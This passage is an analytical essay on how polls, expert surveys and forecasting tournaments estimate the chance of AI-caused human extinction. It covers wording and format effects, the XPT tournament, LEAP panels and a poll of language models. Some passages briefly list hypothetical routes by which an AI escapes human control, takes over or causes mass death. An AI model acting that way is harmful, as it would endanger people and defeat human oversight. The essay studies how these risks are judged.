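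A broader question can also narrow disagreement. In one study, a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics differed by about 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. When both groups then considered a wider set of harms from AI over the next thousand years, including major declines in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The period and the definition changed together, so it is unclear which did more to narrow the gap.

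### AI as one cause among several

A survey can ask about extinction from any cause, or ask separately about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and so on. If the list of causes is complete, the chance of extinction from any cause can't exceed the sum of the chances for each. People often give a higher total when they judge the parts separately than when they judge the whole. Psychologists call splitting an event into parts *unpacking*.

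Tversky and Derek Koehler demonstrated the effect in 1994 by asking Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen American's death. On average, students put the chance of a natural cause at 58%. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Naming heart disease and cancer reminded people of possibilities they had given too little weight.

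A pollster could raise estimates for AI in the same way, by asking separately about each way it might kill everyone. Someone who has never thought about the subject might answer 2% when asked only about extinction from AI. Asked about specific causes, she might give 3% each to an engineered virus, an automated nuclear war, a takeover by machines, a collapse of food supplies and an accident nobody foresaw. If these are independent, her total is about 14%.

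Dividing the event into steps that must *all* occur tends to lower the estimate. Suppose extinction requires that people build extremely capable AI, that it has harmful goals, that it escapes control, that nobody stops it in time and that no one survives. A person who gives each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, must put the overall chance at about 8%, even though they consider each step more likely than not. Adding more required steps tends to lower the result further.

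Question wording may also have affected the dates researchers gave in the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023, some researchers estimated when machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for all *occupations*, after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers and naming a job that might be among the last to go, and their combined date was 2116. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further off, although *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists other possible reasons, such as different understandings of "task" and "occupation". The gap persisted in the December 2024 survey, for which Portfolio gives dates of 2042 and 2098.

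Naming other causes can also lower the estimate for AI if respondents have to divide a fixed total among all the causes. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2003 that people's probability estimates lean towards an equal split among the possibilities they have in mind. If a survey asks people to divide the overall risk of extinction between "AI" and "everything else", an equal split would give AI half. If the options are AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and "other", it would give AI a fifth. The effect is weaker if respondents rate each cause separately, with no fixed total.

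AI Impacts also asked researchers to divide 100% among outcomes of human-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad ("e.g. human extinction"). In 2023 the mean for the extremely bad outcome was 9%, compared with 14.4% to 19.4% for the three separate questions about extinction or disempowerment. The lower mean is surprising, because "extremely bad" is arguably broader and AI Impacts told researchers to assume that such machines would exist. Requiring the answers to add up to 100% probably reduced the highest ones, since a researcher who gives 70% to disaster can see that only 30% is left for every other outcome. The median was 5%, the same as for the general question.

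### Estimates that depend on an "if"

A conditional question asks people to take something for granted, such as that nobody will regulate AI. The answer is an estimate for that situation only. To get from there to the overall risk, one also needs the chance that the condition holds and the risk if it doesn't:

overall risk = (risk if the condition holds × chance that it holds) + (risk if it fails × chance that it fails)

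A respondent might put the risk of extinction at 20% if AI development continues unimpeded and at 2% otherwise. Her overall estimate would be 18.2% if she thinks unimpeded development is 90% likely, and 3.8% if she thinks it is 10% likely. In both cases, she would answer 20% if a pollster asked only about the risk under unimpeded development.

Kestin and Soares added the condition of unimpeded development to the general AI Impacts question, and they acknowledge that this may have raised their Harvard audience's answers. The size of the condition's effect is unknown because the audience, answer options and date also differed from those of the 2023 survey.

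News reports can easily leave out the condition attached to an estimate. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% *if* there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The headline "OpenAI employee sees 70% chance of extinction" would seriously misquote him, because his overall estimate could be much lower. Someone who shares his view and thinks there is a 20% chance of neither regulation nor a slowdown would put the overall risk at 14%, plus any risk that remains if governments or companies do act.

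Conditions can also lower estimates. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 24 kinds of risk, using the definition of catastrophe in the table above. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed that people would adopt cost-effective safety measures, they put only five above 10%. The figure of 18 applies only if people don't adopt those additional measures.

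## Comparing the public with experts and forecasters

The XPT is the main source for comparing the public's estimates of extinction risk with those of experts and experienced forecasters, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups about nearly the same events by the same dates. But the public only filled in a survey, while the forecasters worked on the questions for months, argued about them in teams and competed for prizes.

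### How the tournament worked

Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October 2022. The experts came from several fields, and only about 29 of them specialised in AI. Everyone had to estimate the chance of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and they also answered shorter-range questions, such as how much it would cost to train the largest AI models. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team spent about six months writing definitions. Earlier authors had used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to extinction, which made their estimates impossible to compare.

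Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages. Participants first gave forecasts on their own. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the institute merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Finally, the merged teams read the forecasts and arguments of other teams and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

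Forecasting tournaments usually reward people for being right, which isn't practical for a question about 2100. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Their scores depended only on how close those predictions were, so nobody was rewarded for being right about extinction itself. Someone who believes the risk from AI is 10% but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.5% can honestly enter both numbers, and only the 0.5% affects their score. The idea is that predicting what careful people will conclude requires looking at the same evidence.

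The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they don't reflect what AI systems have done since.

### Where the public ranks

The table sets the public's two medians for extinction by 2100 beside those of the superforecasters and experts, who answered only in percentages.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Public, percentage format | Experts | Public, one-in-X format |
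|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 0.38% (1 in 263) | 2% (1 in 50) | 3% (1 in 33) | 1 in 30 million |
| From any cause | 1% (1 in 100) | 5% (1 in 20) | 6% (1 in 17) | 1 in 15 million |

The 3% median for extinction from AI comes from AI specialists, while the 6% median for extinction from any cause comes from experts in every field. Subtracting 3% from 6% therefore doesn't give the experts' estimate for all causes except AI.

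When the public answers in percentages, its median estimate for AI falls between those of the other two groups, at about five times the superforecasters' and two thirds of the experts'. When it answers in the one-in-X format, its median is about 114,000 times lower than the superforecasters' and 900,000 times lower than the experts'. A writer could cite the percentages to argue that the public takes AI more seriously than superforecasters do, or the one-in-X answers to argue that the public hardly takes it seriously.

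The second comparison is unfair because only the public saw the reference events and answered in odds. The first uses the same format for everyone, but it ranks the groups fairly only if that format affects them all in a similar way. If all three groups answered in the one-in-X format, the public would stay in the middle only if the superforecasters' median fell by a factor of more than 114,000 and the experts' by a factor of less than 900,000. If both fell by a factor of 1,000, the public would still have the lowest median.

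The forecasts for earlier dates give some idea of how people in each group handle small percentages.

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | Public, percentage format | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 2% | 3% |

Superforecasters can evidently express tiny chances without the one-in-X format. Their median estimate for 2030 was one in a million, and their highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest non-zero one. This is a reason to expect a change of format to affect their answers less than the public's.

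The public's median for 2030 is more surprising, because at least half of that sample answered 0.001% or less, while few people in the 2018 survey typed anything between zero and 1%. These college graduates could apparently use very small percentages when extinction seemed very unlikely, yet half of them gave 2% or more for 2100. This makes it less likely that the percentage format alone explains the 2%, and a little more likely that the reference events caused much of the later drop.

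Whether the public falls in the middle also depends on the subject. Its median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 2%, the same as for AI, but the nuclear experts gave about 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%. The public's figure is below the experts' median for AI and above the experts' median for nuclear war because the specialists disagree about which danger is greater.

### Why the experts and superforecasters differed

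The experts were more pessimistic about AI and nuclear war, but both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid impact. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from past impacts, but they have no similar record for AI or nuclear war.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. The AI experts' median estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The gap shrinks over longer periods, as one would expect if many superforecasters thought dangerous AI was possible but a long way off.

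Timing doesn't explain all of it. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% on this assumption, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI in the tournament itself. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So even when both groups took early AGI for granted, the experts' estimate was six times as high. (Only 23 experts answered this question, and it did not define extinction as carefully as the tournament had.)

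Many forecasters with low estimates pointed out how hard it would be to reduce the population below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. Even an AI trying to eliminate humanity might have no reason to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Forecasters with high estimates replied, among other things, that companies and governments would give AI control over critical systems because it was efficient, and that humans might have only a few chances to get its goals right.

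Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion between the two groups did not materially change either group's views, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

Poor debate is one possible explanation. Some participants later said their teams put in little effort, and that some forecasters gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, though the chance can't fall as the deadline gets later. One superforecaster wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and that he couldn't get colleagues who suspected hype to look closely at recent progress in AI.

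The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more focused debate with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, according to Karger, but their views hardly converged. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Poor discussion therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason the tournament ended in disagreement.

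### What else separates a survey from a tournament

Respondents to the public survey didn't work in teams or argue for months. The lack of argument probably doesn't matter much, since argument changed so few forecasts. The hours that forecasters spent reading and writing before and during the debate could matter more. Someone who answers a survey question in a minute may never think about the Sahara or the systems that an AI might control.

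Background reading can also influence forecasts. The tournament's material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. A critic of the tournament suspected that the experts had been reluctant to depart far from these estimates, and that their median of 3% partly reflected them. The superforecasters had the same list and gave 0.38%, so it can't have determined every reader's answer. They may have been less influenced by it, or may have discounted the estimates because most came from a small community of people worried about AI. It is also possible that the experts' forecasts resembled the list only because similar people produced both.

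Recruitment complicates the comparison between experts and superforecasters, since 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity.

If 50 of 100 experts gave more than the median of 3%, and all 42 meetup-goers were among those 50, then only 8 of the other 58 gave more than 3%. The median among those 58 would be lower, perhaps much lower. This is the extreme case. The 42% also covers experts in all fields, so the share among the AI specialists may have been different. Excluding the meetup-goers wouldn't give an unbiased answer either. Some people join the movement because they have studied AI and concluded that it is dangerous, and excluding them would remove experts for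 having reached that conclusion.

Experts were also more likely to drop out (51%) than superforecasters (19%). Spending months on a tournament is a familiar hobby for superforecasters but a more unusual choice for AI researchers, so the researchers who do it may be more interested in extinction than their colleagues are. The institute cautioned that the experts who signed up can't represent everyone in their fields.

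Other surveys suggest that recruitment doesn't explain the whole estimate. AI Impacts surveyed a far larger group of AI researchers, whose median estimate in 2023 was 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, though worried researchers may have been more willing to answer that survey too. The median was higher, at 25% for either outcome before 2100, among 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the field. A headline about what "experts" believe could refer to any of these groups.

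Choosing between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates can decide a practical question. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to assess whether faster scientific progress is good for the world, given that it may help terrorists engineer viruses. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' forecasts imply that faster science is bad on balance if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, while the threshold under the superforecasters' forecasts is vastly higher.

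### What the short-range scores show

One way to choose between the groups is to compare their accuracy so far. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 short-range questions, but the experts did better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
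|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so if the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to one. But a model that is better at one of these tests is usually better at the others, so the questions are far from independent. They may amount to little more than one question, in which case the advantage is closer to three to one. The experts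 also thought what happened was unlikely, on average giving odds of three to one against it.

Some superforecasters gave extinction a low chance partly because they expected AI to progress slowly, and these results give them some reason to raise their estimates. But the results aren't evidence about whether a very capable AI would try to kill people or would succeed, and the two groups disagreed about that even when they assumed that AGI would arrive early.

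The wider set of 38 questions is less informative. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The first rule would put the chance of extinction at 0% every year, and would score well in every year that extinction didn't happen.

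The public did much worse than either group. It scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of participants. This is good evidence that the public's answers to short-range questions deserve less trust, but it doesn't show whether their answers about extinction are too high or too low.

Members of the public who scored better on short-range questions tended to give lower estimates of extinction, but the tournament's participants showed no such pattern. Careless answering may explain the pattern in the public. Someone who types 50% for every question will score badly on events that didn't happen and will also give a very high estimate for extinction. The low estimates would then come from people who were paying attention, which is a reason to trust them more but doesn't make them accurate.

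### Predicting what other people think

Participants also had a track record in reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predicted other people's forecasts. In both groups, those with the best scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters, but about 0.09% among the best-scoring fifth. For extinction by 2050, the median was 1.1% among all AI experts and 0.08% among their best-scoring fifth.

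People who understand others' reasoning may have weighed more of the arguments, and may make better forecasts as a result. The institute has evidence that people with good reciprocal scores make more accurate short-range forecasts. But this may not be enough to conclude that the low estimates come from better forecasters and are therefore closer to the truth.

The later accuracy results undermine that conclusion. If low extinction estimates were a sign of general forecasting skill, people who gave them should also have done better on the 38 short-range questions, but they didn't. People with good reciprocal scores tended to be more accurate on those questions and to give lower extinction estimates, even though accuracy and low estimates were unrelated. These findings are consistent, because two traits can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other.

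Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting *other superforecasters*. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, which gave them an advantage that has little to do with extinction. Their higher scores therefore don't show that their extinction forecasts are more accurate.

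### The expert panel since 2025

The institute's newer project, LEAP, collects forecasts regularly, so it can track changes of opinion that the tournament couldn't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people who work on AI technology, superforecasters and the general public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

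Unlike the tournament's college graduates, LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and it is weighted to match the US population. They are probably more careful than the average survey taker, and regular forecasting may give them practice. But weighting by age or education can't make them typical in how much they enjoy answering questions about the future.

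The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Some of its questions use a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the longest tasks a model completes at a given success rate.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
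|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI completes 8-hour tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks completed with 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Importance of AI by 2040, on a ten-level scale (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The journalist and forecaster Nate Silver devised the ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. (The means on that scale include only people who had answered the same question in 2025.)

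The public expects AI to advance more slowly and have less impact than specialists do, but is also less hopeful about its effects. It is therefore unlikely that the public gave a relatively high chance of extinction in the tournament survey because it expects powerful AI sooner than specialists do. However, the two surveys used different public samples and were years apart.

One of the public's forecasts has already proved too low. At least half of the public predicted that no model would get beyond three hours by the end of the year. But on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which completed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. This is little evidence of which group forecasts better, because the experts' median was only 24 minutes higher. The two groups' forecasts for 8-hour tasks are nine years apart, so they will be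 a much better test.

Superforecasters also expect faster AI progress than they did in the 2022 tournament, when they gave rapid progress lower probabilities than the experts did. They now expect AI to complete 8-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts do. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their mean on the ten-level scale rose by 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.07 for the public. Citations of the superforecasters' 0.38% should give its 2022 date, because their views about AI have changed a good deal since then.

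### From ordinary harm to extinction

Even specialists in forecasting can confuse a share of people with a probability, a mistake that also affects reports on public polls. Critics found it in the Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report. The institute had described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. It then reported the answers as probabilities, so the average expert seemed to see a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate could also answer 23%, if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute corrected both the post and the report.

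The panel's question about mass death covers a less extreme event than extinction, so the answers can't be used as estimates of extinction risk. In the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of the world's population, either from any source or directly because of AI. Such a catastrophe would mean more than 800 million deaths but could leave over seven billion people alive. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100, from any cause, and a 1% chance of extinction. Experts gave 20% and 6%.

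The much smaller harm event in the same survey requires only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' median for this event was the highest, and the public's was the lowest. In 2022, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI had been the lowest. They seem to think serious accidents are likely and extinction is very unlikely. A general question about whether AI is "dangerous" would not show that they hold both views.

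The doubt about formats remains. For a fair comparison with the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, experts and superforecasters would have to answer in the same format after seeing the same reference events.

### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. This range is far narrower than the researchers' range of 0% to 70%, so readers could easily mistake the models' answers for those of a panel that had reached a consensus.

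The models' answers are poor evidence of a consensus because they aren't independent. A thousand people who had all read the same newspaper article might also agree closely, but their agreement would add no evidence beyond the article. Models learn from much of the same text, including articles about expert surveys and well-known estimates of 5% or 10%. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations.

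The answers varied between models. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, and models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers. More expensive models are usually more capable, but price is a rough guide to capability, and a more capable model may also just be better at recalling what people have written. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best guess but raised the upper end of the range they considered plausible.

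Kauk used a single English prompt, which asked for a probability between 0 and 1 with as many decimal places as needed. The study therefore can't show whether models would answer differently if asked for odds, or after reading about lightning and presidents. Testing this would be cheap, since all of the study's 3,330 queries cost about $35.

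## What the answers measure

A woman who tells a pollster that AI has a 15% chance of causing human extinction may have held roughly that belief for some time. She may instead have made up the number when she reached the question, or chosen it to show that she worries about AI or disapproves of it. Or she may mean that extinction seems possible but she has no idea how likely it is. Each interpretation leads to different expectations about her other answers and her behavior.

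| What "15%" expresses | If the format changes | Her confidence | Her priorities and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief she already held | She gives about 1 in 7 in any format, and again next month | High, if she has thought about it a lot | She wants more done about AI than people who say 1% |
| A guess made up on the spot | Her answer follows the examples and options she sees | Low, if she notices that she is guessing | Little connection with her number |
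| Worry or disapproval | Her number may change, but it stays above those of people who worry less | High, because she knows how she feels | She supports restrictions on AI |
| "Possible, but I don't know" | She moves to the middle of the new scale, or picks "don't know" if she can | Low | Little connection with her number |

### Confident answers from people who rarely think about it

In the 2018 survey about extinction from any cause, respondents rated their confidence in each estimate on a slider from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). The median rating was 80 for the 50-year estimate, 65 for the 100-year estimate and 57 for the 500-year estimate. The most common rating was 100 for all three.

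These ratings seem to suggest that respondents were reporting beliefs they already held rather than guessing. The ratings surprised the intern who ran the survey, because people interviewed beforehand had mostly been very unsure of their estimates. But 49 respondents, about one in eight, said they rarely or never thought about human extinction, and about 94 called the survey thought-provoking or something similar. They wrote this in a box for general feedback, so others may have felt the same without mentioning it.

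The wording of the confidence question may explain the contradiction. Someone who had typed 1% then had to rate how confident she was "that there is a 1% chance" of extinction. One reader of the results suggested that she may have typed 1% to mean "very unlikely" and reported high confidence because she was sure of that, rather than of the exact figure. This would also help explain why confidence was highest for the 50-year period, for which more than half of respondents typed 0% or 1%.

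High confidence also doesn't show that a person knows much about the subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares AI researchers' and the public's forecasts of when an AI system will have subjective experience. Median confidence was 52% among the public and 51% among the researchers.

People can struggle to explain a number even when it concerns their own health. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, an interview study, participants who had just seen an estimate of their own cancer risk put a "high" risk at anywhere from 0.5% to 60%. Over half were unclear about why they had chosen their number. People answering a poll about AI usually have much less information to base a number on.

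### Do higher estimates go with higher priorities?

People who believe extinction is likely should generally want more done to prevent it. The 2018 respondents also rated how much the government should prioritise preventing extinction, on a scale from 0 to 10. The correlation between these ratings and their estimates was 0.19 for the 50-year estimates and 0.18 for both the 100-year and 500-year estimates. A correlation of 0.18 means that the estimates account for only about 3% of the variation in priorities.

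A weak correlation doesn't rule out real beliefs. Rounding and careless answers weaken any correlation, so if half the variation in each answer is noise, the correlation between people's underlying beliefs is about 0.36. Some people who expect extinction may also see no point in trying to prevent it. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes research by Billet and colleagues, who note that some historical doomsday movements led to revolutions and others to passive waiting. If half of the pessimists demand action and the other half give up, the correlation could disappear even if they all answer sincerely.

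Stated beliefs are only weakly linked to behaviour on more familiar subjects too. *Are Stated Expectations Actual Beliefs?* (2021), a presentation about survey expectations, notes a weak correlation between people's beliefs and their investments. It also quotes a warning that people who can state probabilities may not normally think in probabilities or use them to make decisions.

In 2018, respondents' median rating was 2.5 for how much they thought the government prioritised preventing extinction and 6.2 for how much it should. Another reader objected that people would probably say the same about education or healthcare. To learn how people rank extinction against other issues, a pollster has to make them choose, as Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) did in three of the five studies in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The five studies had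 2,147 participants in the United States and China and covered extinction in general, with AI as only one possible cause.

The table gives their estimates of the chance of extinction within about a century. It also gives the *required likelihood*, which is how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority.

| Participants | Median estimate | Mean estimate | Median required likelihood |
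|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2022 (185 people) | 5% | 20.1% | 30% |
| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 15% | 22.5% | 40% |
| US, March 2023, no training | 12% | 24.1% | 22% |
| US, March 2023, after training | 5% | 15.2% | 20% |
| US, March 2024 (251 people) | 5% | 15.4% | Not asked |

The American and Chinese samples did not differ significantly, so the gap between 5% and 15% may be due to chance. In 2024, the American participants ranked eight issues by importance. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.73, compared with 2.29 for random ranking, so many people must have placed it near the top or the bottom.

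In July 2022, 62.7% of participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But 71.4% gave a required likelihood above their own estimate, which implies that reducing the risk should not be the highest priority. At least 34% (62.7% + 71.4% − 100%) must therefore have given inconsistent answers. Some of them may have agreed with the statement simply because agreeing is easy.

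Coleman and colleagues then tested whether changing people's numbers would change their priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, which made the scale of human extinction easier to appreciate. Their median required likelihood was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But when both groups weighed preventing extinction against issues such as healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 to +3, they averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

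The training in March 2023 changed people's estimates instead. For 10 to 15 minutes, participants learned to multiply the likelihood of an event by the size of its consequences, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. They learned nothing new about how likely extinction was, but their median estimate was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. The two groups' priorities were almost identical.

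Coleman and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension check, which could explain part of the fall in estimates, but probably not all of it. Careless respondents tend to give high answers, so removing them would lower the median. But they excluded only 37 people in total. Even if all 37 came from the trained group and would have given high answers, the remaining median would be roughly the 44th percentile of that group's answers without the exclusions.

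The unchanged priorities are harder to interpret, because the training may have had two opposite effects. Lower estimates should make extinction a lower priority, but the lesson that unlikely disasters can deserve attention should make it a higher one. The city experiment avoids this problem and is better evidence that priorities don't depend much on the numbers people give.

People can reason about such risks when given the numbers. In experiments by Griffiths and colleagues, 2,072 participants divided resources among threats to humanity's survival. They responded sensibly to how much investment would reduce each threat, though they were too conservative. This suggests another reason the correlations in polls are weak. Someone may think extinction is likely but expect government money to make little difference.

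### Worry and disapproval

Rethink Priorities found little everyday worry in the survey that produced the 15% median, which suggests that the percentages don't mainly express worry. Respondents may have worried little partly because many people don't find such a number alarming. *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* reports that participants saw risks of 12% to 23% as rather low and no reason for worry, even though these were estimates of their own risk of disease.

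About a third of the Americans in the 2022 and 2024 studies by Coleman and colleagues did not call human extinction within 100 years a bad outcome. Roughly a quarter called it neither good nor bad, and almost 7% called it good. These respondents were probably not expressing dread when they estimated the chance of extinction.

Disapproval doesn't explain the numbers well either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of spring 2026, members of the public were less hopeful about AI than the experts, but they gave a much lower estimate of the chance of a major harm event. If they had been using the number to express disapproval, we would expect their estimate to be higher than the experts'.

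Worry and disapproval better explain answers such as "high risk", which also reflect how bad the outcome would be. Political loyalty probably affects those answers too, since Trump voters and their opponents swapped positions on AI between 2023 and 2026.

### Asking the same people again

Researchers can test whether a belief is stable by asking the same person twice. The XPT's follow-up survey asked people again in a new format, and the median fell by a large amount, which suggests that many respondents had no firm number in mind. The Harvard event survey asked the same people about AI twice in the same format.

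On 11 March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after an event that lasted about an hour. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if its development went ahead unimpeded.

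The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, a difference of 20 points between midpoints. The mean, calculated from the midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people (61%) chose the same range again, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Since the median can only move from one range to another, a few people crossing 60% could have been enough to raise it by 20 points.

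The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.)

| Familiarity before the event | People | Chose a higher range | Chose the same range | Chose a lower range | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
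| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern would appear if newcomers had been guessing while experts had settled beliefs. It could also appear if newcomers had sincere beliefs but changed them because they heard more arguments that were new to them. People rated their familiarity only after the event, so those who had changed their minds may have felt in hindsight that they had known little. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

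The study can't show how much the arguments contributed, because there was no control group that answered twice without hearing them. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, or chosen a higher range to show their support. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 57% already put the probability at 40% or more before he spoke. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were less persuaded than those who answered both, the published change is too large.

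The 54 unchanged answers also don't prove that people's beliefs were stable. Respondents could easily remember what they had chosen an hour earlier, and someone's estimate could have moved from 42% to 58% and stayed within the same answer range.

*Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors* (Nguyen, Villaveces and colleagues, 2012) used a study that allows a much longer comparison, though the question was about people's own deaths. Interviewers asked American teenagers in 1994–95 about their chances of living to 35, and asked them again about seven years later. Fourteen percent said 50–50 or worse the first time and 7% the second, but only 2.3% did so both times. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 1% would have done so (0.14 × 0.07), so the answers were somewhat consistent. But roughly five in six of the pessimistic teenagers had become more hopeful, and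 they had good reason to, having survived several more years.

Nearly all American teenagers live to 35, so the pessimists' estimates were far too low. But Nguyen and colleagues report that the pessimists' death rate in young adulthood was about double that of their peers, and triple among those who were pessimistic in the later interviews. The answers were poor estimates of each person's chance of survival, but they identified people at higher risk. Those teenagers knew things about their own lives that could affect how long they lived. Members of the public have no such private knowledge about AI, so differences between their estimates aren't necessarily evidence about the actual risk.

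### Could 15% mean almost zero?

A sceptic can attribute an answer of 15% to uncertainty rather than to a belief that the risk is substantial. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) reports experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In some tasks, people estimated a probability that the researchers could calculate exactly, then rated how certain they were that their estimate was close to the correct answer. Those who were less certain gave answers closer to 50%. Making the task harder made people less certain and moved their answers closer to 50%. Uncertain people therefore tend to overestimate the chance of unlikely events and underestimate the chance of likely ones.

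In a simplified version of their explanation, the answer is a weighted average of what the person believes and 50%:

answer = *w* × belief + (1 − *w*) × 50%

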